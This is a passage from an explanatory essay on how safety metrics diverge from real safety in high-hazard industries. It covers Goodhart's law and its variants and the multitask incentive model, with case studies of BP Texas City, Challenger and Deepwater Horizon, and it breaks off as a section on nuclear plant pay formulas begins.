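# How Safety Goals Drift from Safety in Nuclear Power, Other High-Hazard Industries and AI Companies

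## How a safety goal and its measure come apart

An industry is high-hazard if accidents are rare but a single one can kill many people. Oil refining, nuclear power and commercial aviation are familiar examples. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are a newer and more disputed candidate.

An organisation's nominal safety goal is the aim it states in policies, annual targets and promises to regulators and the public. Its actual goal is the aim its decisions serve when safety conflicts with output, cost or schedule. If the two differ, the difference can stay hidden for years, because most decisions involve no such conflict.

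Suppose a refinery has a worn relief valve, which is meant to open when pressure in a vessel climbs too high. During a planned shutdown, with the scaffolding up and a spare in the store, replacing it costs next to nothing. A company that ranks safety first would replace it, and so would a company that ranks output first, because the job will only be more awkward later. An observer can't tell from the replacement which priority a company holds. Now suppose the valve fails an inspection in a month of high fuel prices, and replacing it means stopping a unit that earns $1 million a day. The two companies now have reason to act differently, so an observer can learn something about a company's priorities from what it does.

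Taken alone, the decision to keep the unit running is still weak evidence that the managers put output first. They may believe, on a reasonable reading of the inspection, that the valve will hold. If they are wrong, they misjudged the risk, which doesn't show that they prioritized output. To tell which happened, one needs to know what the managers knew, what the alternatives cost, and whether the same choice recurs. "Actual goal" is also shorthand, because people in the same company can have different priorities. Without anyone lying, a board may sincerely put safety first while a plant manager two levels down, with a budget to meet, puts it second.

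### Why organisations count something else

Major accidents are too rare for an organisation to measure its safety by counting them, and most people underestimate the problem.

Suppose 100 similar plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident in any year. Over ten years, or 1,000 plant-years, the expected number of accidents is one. If the risk doubles, the expected number is two. The chance of seeing no accident is about 37% at the lower risk (0.999 to the power of 1,000) and about 14% at the doubled risk (0.998 to the power of 1,000). An observer who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely would, after ten years without an accident, put the probability of the lower one at about 73%. That is some evidence of lower risk, but too little to rely on when a town's safety is at stake. Exactly one accident in ten years would be even weaker evidence, since the chance of that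 is 37% at the lower risk and 27% at the higher.

A single plant's record is much weaker evidence. The plant has a 99% chance of going ten years without a disaster at the lower risk and a 98% chance at the higher, so a manager who cites such a record has given almost no evidence that the risk is the lower one. The whole fleet of 100 would need about 30 years without a disaster to favour the lower risk by 20 to 1, and a fleet that had the lower risk would achieve this only about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the plants fail independently and that the risk stays constant. A design flaw common to every plant would make the record a poorer guide to the risk.

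A safety indicator is something countable that stands for safety, such as an injury rate, an inspector's rating, a count of overdue repairs or, at an AI developer, a score on a safety test. Indicators can reveal changes quickly. If a plant with 1,000 workers had ten injuries a year from falls, cuts and the like, and that number doubled, the manager would probably notice within the year. An indicator also gives a figure every month or quarter that head office can use to compare plants and lawyers can write into a contract. Without any indicators, an organisation could learn only from its accidents, so the case for using them is strong. Problems start when pay, reputation or permission to operate depends on the figure, because people then change how they act.

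### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known account of that trouble comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities changed how they managed money and credit. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of his 1975 conference paper. Earlier data had suggested a fairly steady relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. Central banks therefore targeted the growth of a chosen measure of money as a step towards controlling inflation, and in many countries the relation then broke down. According to a first-person account in Goodhart's voice, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) without giving its origin, the breakdown was worst for whichever measure a country had chosen.

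Goodhart said in 1975 that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The reposted account describes this as a throwaway line based on only limited observation. People now cite Goodhart's law as though someone had proved it.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, independently reached a similar idea, arguably before Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples, police departments judged by the share of crimes they solve, shows both effects. Officers can raise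 the share by failing to record complaints, which makes the figure misleading. A burglar can also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, some he did not commit, and this corrupts the justice process that the figure was meant to monitor.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the well-known sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the audit of British universities. Keith Hoskin had written nearly the same sentence a year earlier.

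Goodhart's, Campbell's and Strathern's formulations make different claims, though people treat them as interchangeable. Goodhart's concerns a statistical relation, which can fail even when everyone is honest. Campbell's is that heavier use of a measure increases the pressure to distort it, and that the damage extends to the activity being measured. Strathern's leaves out both the statistics and the mechanism, and replaces a gradual tendency with a rule that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Taken literally, this would make every target worthless, which is too strong because plenty of targets still carry some information. In high-hazard work, the damage to the activity itself is probably the greatest worry. A workforce that learns to hide small injuries makes the injury rate unreliable and also deprives the plant of reports it could have learned from.

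In the cases that follow, Goodhart's law means roughly that when people are pressed to improve a measure that tracks a goal, the measure tends to stop tracking it. The law does not apply to a measure that never tracked safety, which fails for a different reason.

### Four ways for a measure to fail under pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the mechanisms into four types. In their set-up, a regulator, or equally a company's head office, has a true goal G but can act directly only on a metric M. It accepts only states of the world in which M reaches some threshold. The paper's examples are mostly about wind speeds and school tests, so the plant examples here are invented.

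The regressional variant can arise from noise alone, when the measure M equals the goal G plus a random error. Suppose head office scores its plants by inspection and uses the best scorers as models for the rest. Each score reflects the plant's true condition plus some luck, such as which day the inspector came. If luck varies as much as true condition does, and both follow a normal distribution, a plant that scores 20 points above average will on average be only 10 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects because it affects every inexact measure. It is also the mildest, since high scorers are still better than average plants, though by less than their scores suggest.

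In the extremal variant, selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Suppose that among plants that run for up to a year between shutdowns, a long run is a sign of good maintenance. Head office starts to favour the longest runs, and some plants reach three years. By then, parts that can't be inspected during operation have worn thin, and a longer run means more hidden damage. The relation was real in the range people had observed, but the practical difficulty is that nobody had data from outside it. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, when training AI models, the point where the relation fails cannot be located in advance.

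The causal variant can result from a well-intentioned change. Worn equipment sets off alarms in the control room, so a low alarm count goes with a plant in good order. To reduce nuisance alarms, an engineer raises the levels at which they sound, perhaps with good reason, since too many alarms are also a hazard. The count falls but the equipment is as worn as before, so a low count no longer indicates a plant in good order. In the paper's terms, the engineer is the "regulator" and has intervened on a variable in the causal chain between goal and metric.

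The adversarial variant arises when other people have aims of their own. The standard illustration is a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. A refinery could repeat the mistake by paying workers for every leaking pipe joint they report. Some workers would look harder for leaks, but others might loosen joints. The problem can arise even without incentives, because an agent who knows which metric the regulator will use can select for cases that look good on it.

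Manheim and Garrabrant's paper offers definitions and toy models but no evidence on how often each mechanism operates, and it says that the mechanisms often occur together. Distinguishing them is useful mainly because they need different remedies. Averaging an inspection score over several years reduces the noise in it but does nothing about loosened joints. Campbell leaned towards the obvious remedy of adding more indicators, but Manheim and Garrabrant hold that several metrics together behave much like a single one.

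### What happens to work that nobody measures

Related to Goodhart's law, which is about the measure itself, is economic work on the tasks a measure leaves out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a principal, such as an employer, who hires an agent to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. In one of its opening examples, a production worker must both make goods and look after the machines. If the worker is paid by the piece, they may neglect the machines.

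The agent chooses a list of efforts t, one for each task. Efforts generate signals x, which equal some function of effort, μ(t), plus random error. Pay is linear in the signals:

w = αᵀx + β

Here β is a fixed salary and α is a list of bonus rates, one per signal. With two signals the equation reads w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β. The agent values this contract at

αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

which is expected pay, minus the personal cost of effort C(t), minus a charge for risk. That charge grows with the agent's dislike of risk, r, and with the size of the measurement errors, which the matrix Σ records. The result that matters for safety follows from one further assumption, that the cost of effort depends only on the total amount of effort. Tasks then compete for the same attention, and a higher bonus on one draws effort away from the others.

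An invented example shows the size of the effect. A plant manager has ten hours a day to divide between production, y, and maintenance, m. Each production hour is worth $60 to the company. Maintenance is worth 240 times the square root of m, so its first hour is worth $240, its fourth about $64 and its fifth about $57. The company would therefore like four hours of maintenance and six of production. It can measure production but not maintenance, whose value comes years later as avoided breakdowns, so the pay equation, w = αy + β, has a bonus rate only for production. The example ignores measurement error and assumes that the manager cares somewhat about the company, valuing each dollar it gains as much as ten cents of personal pay.

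| Bonus per production hour | Production hours | Maintenance hours | Daily value to the company, before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6 | 4 | $840 |
| $6 | 9 | 1 | $780 |
| $18 | 9.75 | 0.25 | $705 |

With no bonus, the manager's small concern for the company is enough to produce the right division of hours, because no bonus competes with it. A bonus of $6 an hour removes three of the four hours of maintenance, and a bonus of $18 leaves only a quarter of an hour. At $18, measured production is up by more than 60% and the value to the company is down by 16%, but the monthly figures show only the rise in production. The fixed salary β does not affect these results. A manager who cared only about pay would drop maintenance entirely for a bonus of one cent.

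Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude, contrary to ordinary management instinct, that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on every other task that competes with it for attention. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage. When the employer owns an asset whose condition nobody can value well, the person who runs it should have only weak rewards for output. The employer can also group the easily measured tasks into one job and give the rest to somebody else, which at a plant would mean a maintenance department with its own head and no production bonus. Or it can restrict the competing activity by rule, for example by requiring a minimum number of maintenance hours.

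This is theory, and the evidence cited for it concerns sales forces and franchises, not safety. The theory also depends heavily on its assumption about competing tasks. If neglected maintenance causes breakdowns within the period that pay covers, neglect lowers both output and the bonus, so a production bonus rewards maintenance too. How quickly neglect reduces output varies with the equipment. A leaking pump may stop a plant within a month, while slow corrosion in a pressure vessel may take ten years to affect output.

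### Four routes from safety to something else

In actual organisations the nominal goal and the actual one part company by a handful of routes. Four cover most of the ground.

- The indicator covers a different hazard. Personal safety, the protection of individual workers from common injuries, and process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and releases, depend on different equipment and different habits. A plant can be good at one and bad at the other, as BP's Texas City refinery was when managers took comfort from its injury rate. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen, and strictly it is no instance of Goodhart's law, because the measure may never have tracked the larger hazard.
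- Someone alters the record. A supervisor books an injured worker as on holiday, or an inspector signs for a test that did not take place. The people receiving the figures may not look hard. The account reposted as *Goodhart’s law* makes the point that authorities who have set a target also want to report success, and may therefore let manipulation pass.
- Production pays more. The indicator can be sound and the record honest, and safety still loses because the rewards for output are larger, sooner or more certain. This is the manager with the $18 bonus. It can also operate on a whole company through its customers, its lenders or a competitor about to reach the market first.
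- Someone changes the standard when it binds. A limit stands for years while nothing comes near it. Then it is about to stop a shipment, a restart or a launch, and the organisation redefines it, grants an exemption or finds that it never applied.

The fourth is the hardest to judge from outside, because good organisations also revise their standards, for example when new tests show that an old limit was needlessly strict. Outsiders can better tell a justified revision from a weakened standard if they know whether new evidence about the hazard came before the change, and whether the organisation was interested in the question before the limit began to cost it money. They also need the old text of the standard, which organisations do not always keep publicly available.

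Each route leaves different evidence. Comparing a record with an independent one, such as hospital admissions, reveals alterations. Anyone who checks what an indicator counts can see before any accident that it doesn't match the hazard. Contracts and bonus plans show strong rewards for output. Several routes can be available at once, and a company under heavy pressure to produce has more reason to use all of them.

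### Normal accidents and the normalisation of deviance

Disasters also happen where stated and actual goals agree, so an accident by itself is poor evidence that an organisation put something else ahead of safety. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the strongest case for this in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that some systems will produce catastrophes however hard their operators try to prevent them, because the parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow at the time, and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. His leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close.

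If Perrow is right about a given technology, better bonus plans and more honest records will reduce its accidents only so far. The remedies are to simplify the system, build in slack, or do without the technology. His theory and the account of drifting goals can both be true of the same plant, but they predict different evidence. After a pure normal accident, investigators should find that people took costly precautions and that a combination of failures nobody had imagined caused the accident anyway. If goals had drifted, they should find that somebody understood a warning and had a reason, usually financial, for not acting on it.

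The normalisation of deviance is easy to confuse with drift in goals. It is the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule because earlier departures caused no disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her 1996 study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and the design was meant to keep hot gas from reaching them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring. More erosion followed on later flights. Each time, engineers and managers analysed the damage, found a safety margin that seemed sufficient, and flew again, until they came to expect erosion that the design did not allow.

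On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching in the cold forecast for the next morning, because cold stiffens the rubber seals in them. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died.

On Vaughan's reading, the managers followed the review procedure and believed the result, and did not knowingly sacrifice safety to meet a schedule. Their idea of an acceptable risk had shifted in small steps, each of which looked reasonable next to the one before. In Vaughan's account, people may not notice that a standard has changed, whereas in the fourth route above they change it knowing that it is in their way. The two can be hard to separate, as they are with Challenger. The presidential commission that investigated the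 loss also described heavy pressure to keep up the flight rate, and such pressure makes people more willing to accept a reassuring analysis.

The shuttle programme treated its past safe flights as evidence of safety, the same reasoning that treats a decade without accidents as evidence of safety. Before Challenger's last mission, the 25th shuttle flight, all 24 crews had returned safely. Even if the risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would still have been about 38%.

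## BP's Texas City refinery and the injury rate

On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Less than a year earlier, the refinery's managers had reported their best injury rate ever. The fullest account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. At the board's urging, BP also commissioned an outside review by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel examined how BP managed safety at all five of its American refineries. Under its charter, the panel was not to assign blame or duplicate the search for the accident's root causes.

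### Filling the tower

The refinery was the third largest in the United States, and Amoco had owned it until it merged with BP in 1999. In early 2005 about 1,800 BP employees worked there, along with about 800 maintenance contractors. One unit, which made high-octane components for petrol, included a distillation tower 170 feet tall. BP had shut the section containing the tower for a month of maintenance and was about to restart it. Amoco had concluded in 1996, from 15 years of its own data, that accidents were ten times as likely during a startup as during normal operation.

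The tower normally held only a shallow pool of liquid at the bottom, so its level instrument covered a 5-foot span within the lowest 9 feet. Workers had reported that the instrument was inaccurate, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair it during the shutdown. On 22 March a supervisor told technicians to stop checking alarms because the unit was starting up, then initialled the startup procedure as though the checks were complete.

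Early the next morning the night crew filled the tower to just above the instrument's range. One high-level alarm sounded at 3.09 a.m. and stayed on. A second, independent alarm should have sounded soon afterwards but did not. Shortly before 10 a.m. the day crew resumed pumping liquid in. The procedure also required them to send liquid out to storage, but an operator had closed the outlet valve, and none left the tower for about three hours. An experienced supervisor went home at 10.47 a.m. because of a family emergency, and nobody replaced him.

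The instrument measured the liquid level by the buoyancy of a float. Once liquid covered the float completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density. The furnace heated the liquid and lowered its density, so the displayed level fell while the tower filled.

| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11.16 a.m. | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11.50 a.m. | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12.42 p.m. | 8 ft | 140 ft |
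| 1.04 p.m. | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

At about 1.14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down the outside. The weight of the liquid tripled the pressure at the relief valves below, and they opened for six minutes. They discharged into a blowdown drum, a 1950s design with a tall open stack. A safer installation would have sent the discharge to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour. The drum overfilled, and flammable liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated into a cloud. A diesel pickup truck idling about 25 feet from the drum probably ignited the cloud.

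All 15 people killed were contractors in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which BP had placed 121 feet from the drum. Most of those killed or injured did not need to be near the unit during a startup. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, later fined BP $21 million, the largest penalty the agency had ever issued at the time. The explosion also led to more than 3,000 lawsuits and BP's guilty plea to a felony under the Clean Air Act, according to *Beware Sunny Days* (Caron, 2021).

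### What managers believed

Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery wrote to his supervisors that their safety performance in 2005 had begun so well that it "may be the best ever". He thanked them for safety efforts that had persuaded a vice-president to raise the site's bonus scores. The refinery had earned over $1 billion in 2004, more than any other BP refinery.

The recordable injury rate is the number of injuries and illnesses a year, broadly those needing more than first aid, for every 100 full-time workers. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins notes that the rate at Texas City was a third of the industry average, and that the whole workforce received a bonus for its improvement in 2004 (Hopkins (2009), *Thinking about process safety indicators*). Three workers died at the site that year. OSHA's version of the rate excludes deaths, and BP's version counted each death as one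 injury.

Other figures were getting worse. Managers tracked losses of containment, meaning leaks and spills from the equipment, but were not held accountable for them. These rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Fuller reporting might explain part of the rise, but the refinery had also lost $136 million to process accidents in 2004 by August, over 90% of the total for all BP's refineries.

The refinery also had many written warnings. In 2002 a new site director found its equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which warned of a major accident. A follow-up traced the problem to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. Workers had discovered that the pipe was thinning during the previous shutdown, but nobody repaired it. BP's investigators found that the site's incentives "may encourage hiding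 mistakes". In January 2005 consultants from the Telos Group, who had surveyed 1,080 employees, told managers they had never met such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people closest to the equipment. The refinery's own safety plan, dated 15 March 2005, warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

Executives above the refinery knew about much of this. The vice-president for health and safety in BP's refining business said that executives had considered stepping in further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved. The injury rate did more damage than having no indicator would have, because executives took it as a reason to set aside specific evidence of danger. The reports they received were also poor. The refining division's 2004 summary for BP's chief executive described real advances in safety but left out Texas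 City's three deaths. The Baker Panel found that data from individual refineries were lost in combined figures as they were reported up the company.

Most of those involved probably believed that the injury rate measured safety, rather than using it as an excuse, though the mistake suited them because acting on the other evidence would have cost money. BP had good reason to know better. In 2004, three of its senior safety engineers, including one who managed process safety at Texas City, published an article on the lessons of three serious incidents in 2000 at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. They warned that counts of days away from work were a poor guide to process safety. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that many BP managers, including senior executives, knew little about those lessons. The mistake was also common outside BP. OSHA chose which workplaces to inspect largely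 by their injury rates, and so paid less attention to sites like Texas City.

### Budgets and bonuses

In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target of cutting cash costs by at least 25%. The head of one BP refinery thought this was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target. It cut maintenance and inspection staff, training courses and fire drills, and it reduced capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by 45% in a year. Most of the decline had begun under Amoco, and total maintenance spending fell 41% between 1992 and 1999. In late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut to the following year's budget. The refinery's head argued that this was too much and got less than half of the money restored.

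BP compared its refineries with competitors' through Solomon Associates, a benchmarking firm whose figures suggested that Texas City spent more on maintenance than similar plants. This gave executives some grounds for seeing a cut as efficient. But Solomon's figures for 2004 also ranked Texas City last of 29 Gulf Coast refineries for the share of time its equipment was fit to run. High spending and poor availability together suggest that the plant was repairing things after they broke. Maintenance spending had risen by a third in 2003 and 2004, and much of the increase went on unplanned shutdowns and failures.

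The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's executives had impaired process safety. The Baker Panel did not find enough information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money. Both may be right, since executives can underfund maintenance without deciding to make a plant dangerous. There is strong evidence that BP put cost ahead of the condition of the equipment at Texas City, because it made the same choice for years and managers had seen written accounts of the consequences. In 2002, for example, engineers proposed connecting the blowdown drum to a flare, and BP chose a cheaper option. The evidence that anyone in London knowingly accepted a higher chance of an explosion is much weaker.

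BP's bonus plan for the site gave cost a weight of 50% and safety 10%. In 2003 and 2004, the plan's only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. Managers also had individual performance contracts, in which health, safety and environmental measures usually made up less than 20%. The safety measures in these contracts covered deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents, but not leaks, overdue inspections or failed equipment.

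Hopkins thinks the bonus plan affected safety even though so little of the money depended on it, and he takes the low injury rate as a sign of this. He argues that a bonus also works as praise, especially when it comes after a favourable performance review. For very senior people, whose shares are worth far more than any safety bonus, he thinks praise must account for almost all of the effect. This is plausible, but one site's low injury rate can't prove it, because BP was also spending heavily on personal safety programmes.

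A change in the pay formula offers some further evidence. Until 2003, the formula included the completion rate for process-safety corrective actions, such as repairs called for in an audit. That rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager blamed BP's removal of the measure. Budgets were also tight in those years, so pay may not have been the whole cause, but the multitask model would predict such a fall. Workers told Telos much the same, saying that injuries counted for or against a manager now, while the results of neglected equipment might appear only after someone else had taken over.

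### Why an injury rate says little about explosions

Hopkins distinguishes personal safety from process safety by the type of hazard. Personal safety hazards, such as falls, electric shocks and vehicle accidents, usually have little to do with what a plant processes. They cause most injuries and most deaths at work, so injury statistics mainly reflect how well a company controls them.

The risk of an explosion has little effect on a refinery's injury rate. Suppose a refinery with 1,800 workers has 18 recordable injuries in an average year, or 1 per 100 workers. An explosion would injure 50 people, and as the equipment decays, the yearly chance of one rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The risk is now ten times as high, but the expected number of injuries rises by only 0.45 a year (50 × 0.009). Even at the higher risk, 99 years in 100 pass without an explosion, and in those years the risk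 doesn't affect the injury rate.

Hopkins points out that no airline would judge the safety of its flights by how often baggage handlers and other staff get hurt. Following Andrew Hale, another safety researcher, he traces the confusion in other industries to a misreading of the Heinrich triangle, an old diagram with many minor accidents at its base and a few major ones at the top. People took it to mean that minor accidents lead to major ones, and concluded that preventing cuts and falls would also prevent explosions.

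Hopkins had made the same argument about an earlier disaster. In September 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, in Victoria, Australia, killed two workers and cut off most of the state's gas for about two weeks. A heat exchanger had lost its supply of warm oil and become so cold that its steel turned brittle, and it broke when operators restored the flow. Esso had an impeccable record on injuries that cost working time, but it managed its major hazards poorly. The plant had already had an unusual low-temperature incident, which Hopkins thinks the company should have treated as a warning.

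The focus on injuries also determined where Texas City put its effort. In 2004, employees reported 48,000 safety observations under a programme in which they watched one another work, but these observations rarely covered the equipment or what managers did. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the level instrument in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups, and nobody reported it.

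### Leading and lagging indicators

The Baker Panel recommended that BP adopt both leading and lagging indicators of process safety. A lagging indicator is usually defined as a record of things that have already gone wrong, and a leading indicator as a warning before they do. Hopkins argues that the distinction is muddled and matters little. The panel criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators, yet its own most prominent proposal was a count of fires, explosions, leaks and process injuries, which are all lagging indicators. BP's injury rate was a poor guide to process safety because it covered the wrong hazards.

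He found a similar muddle in a 2006 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The guide measures safety activity, such as the share of alarm tests that staff carry out on schedule, as well as failures that the tests reveal and failures in use, when an alarm doesn't sound during an actual upset. A failed test counts as a leading indicator under the guide's formal definition, but as a lagging one where the guide contrasts inputs with outcomes. The distinction between testing and its results matters in practice because the share of tests done on time doesn't measure how many alarms work. A plant may test every alarm on schedule and find that many fail.

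Hopkins would ask whether the events an indicator counts happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. The answer depends on how many sites the indicator covers. A regulator can use the death rate of a whole industry, but a single plant may go many years without a death and has to count something more frequent. His rule is to start with the unwanted events themselves and move to earlier steps only as far as necessary to find something that happens often enough. If Chinese coal mines doubled their safety audits and just as many miners still died, he says, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

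Texas City had around 600 leaks a year, more than enough to calculate a rate. Some warnings, like the cold incident at Longford, are too unusual to track with a rate, and Hopkins wants companies to look for those and act on them too.

### How good the injury rate is at its own job

Even as a measure of personal safety, the injury rate has two weaknesses. The first is that injuries can be concealed. In a 2008 study, the psychologists Tahira Probst, Ty Brubaker and Anthony Barsotti compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors on a large American construction site with medical insurance claims. Firms where workers thought poorly of management's attitude to safety had left out 81% of the injuries they should have recorded, and the other firms had left out 47%. The study did not examine whether bonuses affect reporting. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal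 programmes for Congress, found little research on whether safety rewards discourage reporting, though several experts thought that they could.

In 2013 a federal court sentenced Walter Cardin, a safety manager at the Shaw Group, to six and a half years in prison for hiding injuries at three nuclear sites of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Shaw had collected more than $2.5 million in safety bonuses based on his records. At Texas City, the safety plan of March 2005 stated that staff were not reporting every incident, "in fear of consequences". Caron, a company lawyer who offers an opinion and no data, expects similar pressure on audits, where auditors may look less hard if head office wants fewer findings.

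The injury rate's other weakness is that it varies by chance. At the invented refinery with 18 injuries in an average year, chance alone would put the count between 10 and 27 in about 19 years out of 20. A manager could earn a bonus one year and lose it the next without any change in safety. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021), Matthew Hallowell and colleagues examined 17 years of data covering more than three trillion hours of work. They concluded that 96% to 98% of the change in companies' total recordable incident rates (TRIR) was random, and they found no discernible link between the rate and deaths. The random share shrinks as the workforce grows or the period lengthens, but a single company's rate over a month or a year gives little basis for a bonus.

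The long-term trend across the United States is more encouraging. Private employers recorded 10.9 injuries and illnesses per 100 workers in 1972 and 2.4 in 2023. Concealment can't explain most of that drop, because workplace deaths, which are much harder to hide, also fell, from about 38 a day in 1970 to 15 a day in 2023, while the workforce roughly doubled. Some of the drop came from jobs moving out of factories and mines. Between 2009 and 2023, however, the recorded injury rate fell by a third while the death rate hardly moved.

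The Baker Panel credited BP with significant improvement in personal safety, which presumably spared many people serious falls and vehicle accidents. A company that stopped counting injuries would lose an inexpensive measure that does some good.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas burst from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP had hired from Transocean. Eleven people died, nine of them Transocean employees, and the well leaked for 87 days. Managers from both companies had flown out to the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work.

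Hopkins described their visit in his 2012 book *Disastrous Decisions*. The visitors asked about personal hazards such as slips and falls. They also passed through the cabin where the crew was puzzling over a pressure test meant to show whether the cement had sealed the well. The crew eventually accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings. The visitors had the experience to question it, but they were focused on personal safety.

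A quarter of Transocean executives' annual bonus depended on safety, measured by the frequency and potential severity of incidents. In its 2011 statement to shareholders, the company called 2010 the "best year in safety performance in our company's history", and it paid the executives part of the safety bonus. After a public outcry, they gave that money to a fund for the victims' families.

BP had received the Baker Panel's report three years earlier. The report covered refineries, and BP was slow to apply its lesson to drilling. Longford, Texas City and Deepwater Horizon show that a site with an excellent injury rate can still be extremely dangerous. They don't show that a low rate is a bad sign, because people remember these cases for their explosions, and many plants and rigs with few injuries never have a disaster.

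### Counting leaks instead

After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked the industry to keep occupied trailers away from hazardous equipment, a part of the repair that involved no indicator. According to a later CSB digest, Husky's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had moved its contractors' trailers out of the refinery in the early 2000s, and from 2013 it required blast-resistant trailers during maintenance shutdowns. Nobody died when that refinery exploded in 2018.

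Both Texas City inquiries called for a common set of indicators. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade body, published one as Recommended Practice 754 in April 2010, the month of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The United Steelworkers union took part in the drafting until it withdrew in 2009. The standard sorts events and measures into four tiers.

- Tier 1 covers the most serious losses of containment, for example a leak that causes a death or a large fire, or one that releases more than a set quantity of a substance within an hour.
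- Tier 2 covers leaks with smaller consequences.
- Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety systems, such as a relief valve that opens or a process that goes outside its safe limits.
- Tier 4 covers safety work itself, such as overdue inspections and unfinished corrective actions.

Companies report the first two tiers externally and use the other two internally. All four track the right hazards, unlike the injury rate. The high liquid levels in Texas City's tower would have counted as Tier 3 events repeatedly in the years before 2005, if someone had recorded them.

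Tier 1 events are also rare enough that a single refinery's annual count varies widely by chance. A refinery that averages four a year will have between one and eight in about 19 years out of 20, even if its safety doesn't change. The rate is useful for judging an industry or a very large company, but much less useful for judging one plant manager.

At least some companies now base pay partly on these figures. In October 2010 BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, made safety the only basis for employees' bonuses for that year's fourth quarter. BP's pay reports from the mid-2010s list Tier 1 events and losses of containment among the measures for executive bonuses, alongside the injury rate, and Shell has used Tier 1 and 2 events in the same way. Financial and operating results still carry more weight at both companies.

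People can also game the new measures, as Goodhart's law implies. Hopkins, who urged caution in tying pay to any indicator, thought measures of activity were the most vulnerable because managers can improve them without lying. For example, they can shorten a course so that more people complete their training, or close an audit finding with a superficial fix. This casts some doubt on the 95% completion rate that Texas City achieved while bonuses depended on it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that people there habitually ticked off safety tasks that nobody had done.

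A count of failures is safer to reward because falsifying it takes some dishonesty, but the definitions leave room for judgement. The Baker Panel's definition of a fire covered nine kinds of event, including soot inside a tower and a short circuit in a 120-volt switch. Under the petroleum institute's standard, somebody often has to estimate how much escaped in an hour, and a slightly lower estimate can move a leak from Tier 1 to Tier 2. Comparing the tiers gives a partial check. Small leaks should greatly outnumber large ones, so a plant that reports few small leaks relative to large ones is probably missing some.

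Hopkins would still tie pay to process safety, but carefully. When an activity measure looks bad, he would find out why before penalizing anyone, because the people responsible may lack the staff to do the work, and a penalty would only teach them to do it badly. He would also set individual goals for senior managers. A personnel manager, for example, can do little about gas leaks but can make sure that a plant fills its safety-critical jobs. These goals don't need to be numerical. At one company Hopkins studied, the chief executive judged how far each manager had met them.

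## Paying nuclear plants to stay online: the Pilgrim formula of 1989

BP wrote its own bonus plan for Texas City, but in American nuclear power, state governments wrote some of the pay formulas and applied them to whole companies. State utility commissions controlled what electricity companies could charge, while the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed the reactors and regulated their safety. During the 1980s many states tied a utility's revenue to how much electricity its reactors produced, and by 1990 the NRC was worried enough about the effect on safety to draft a policy on the practice.

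### Why states wrote the formulas

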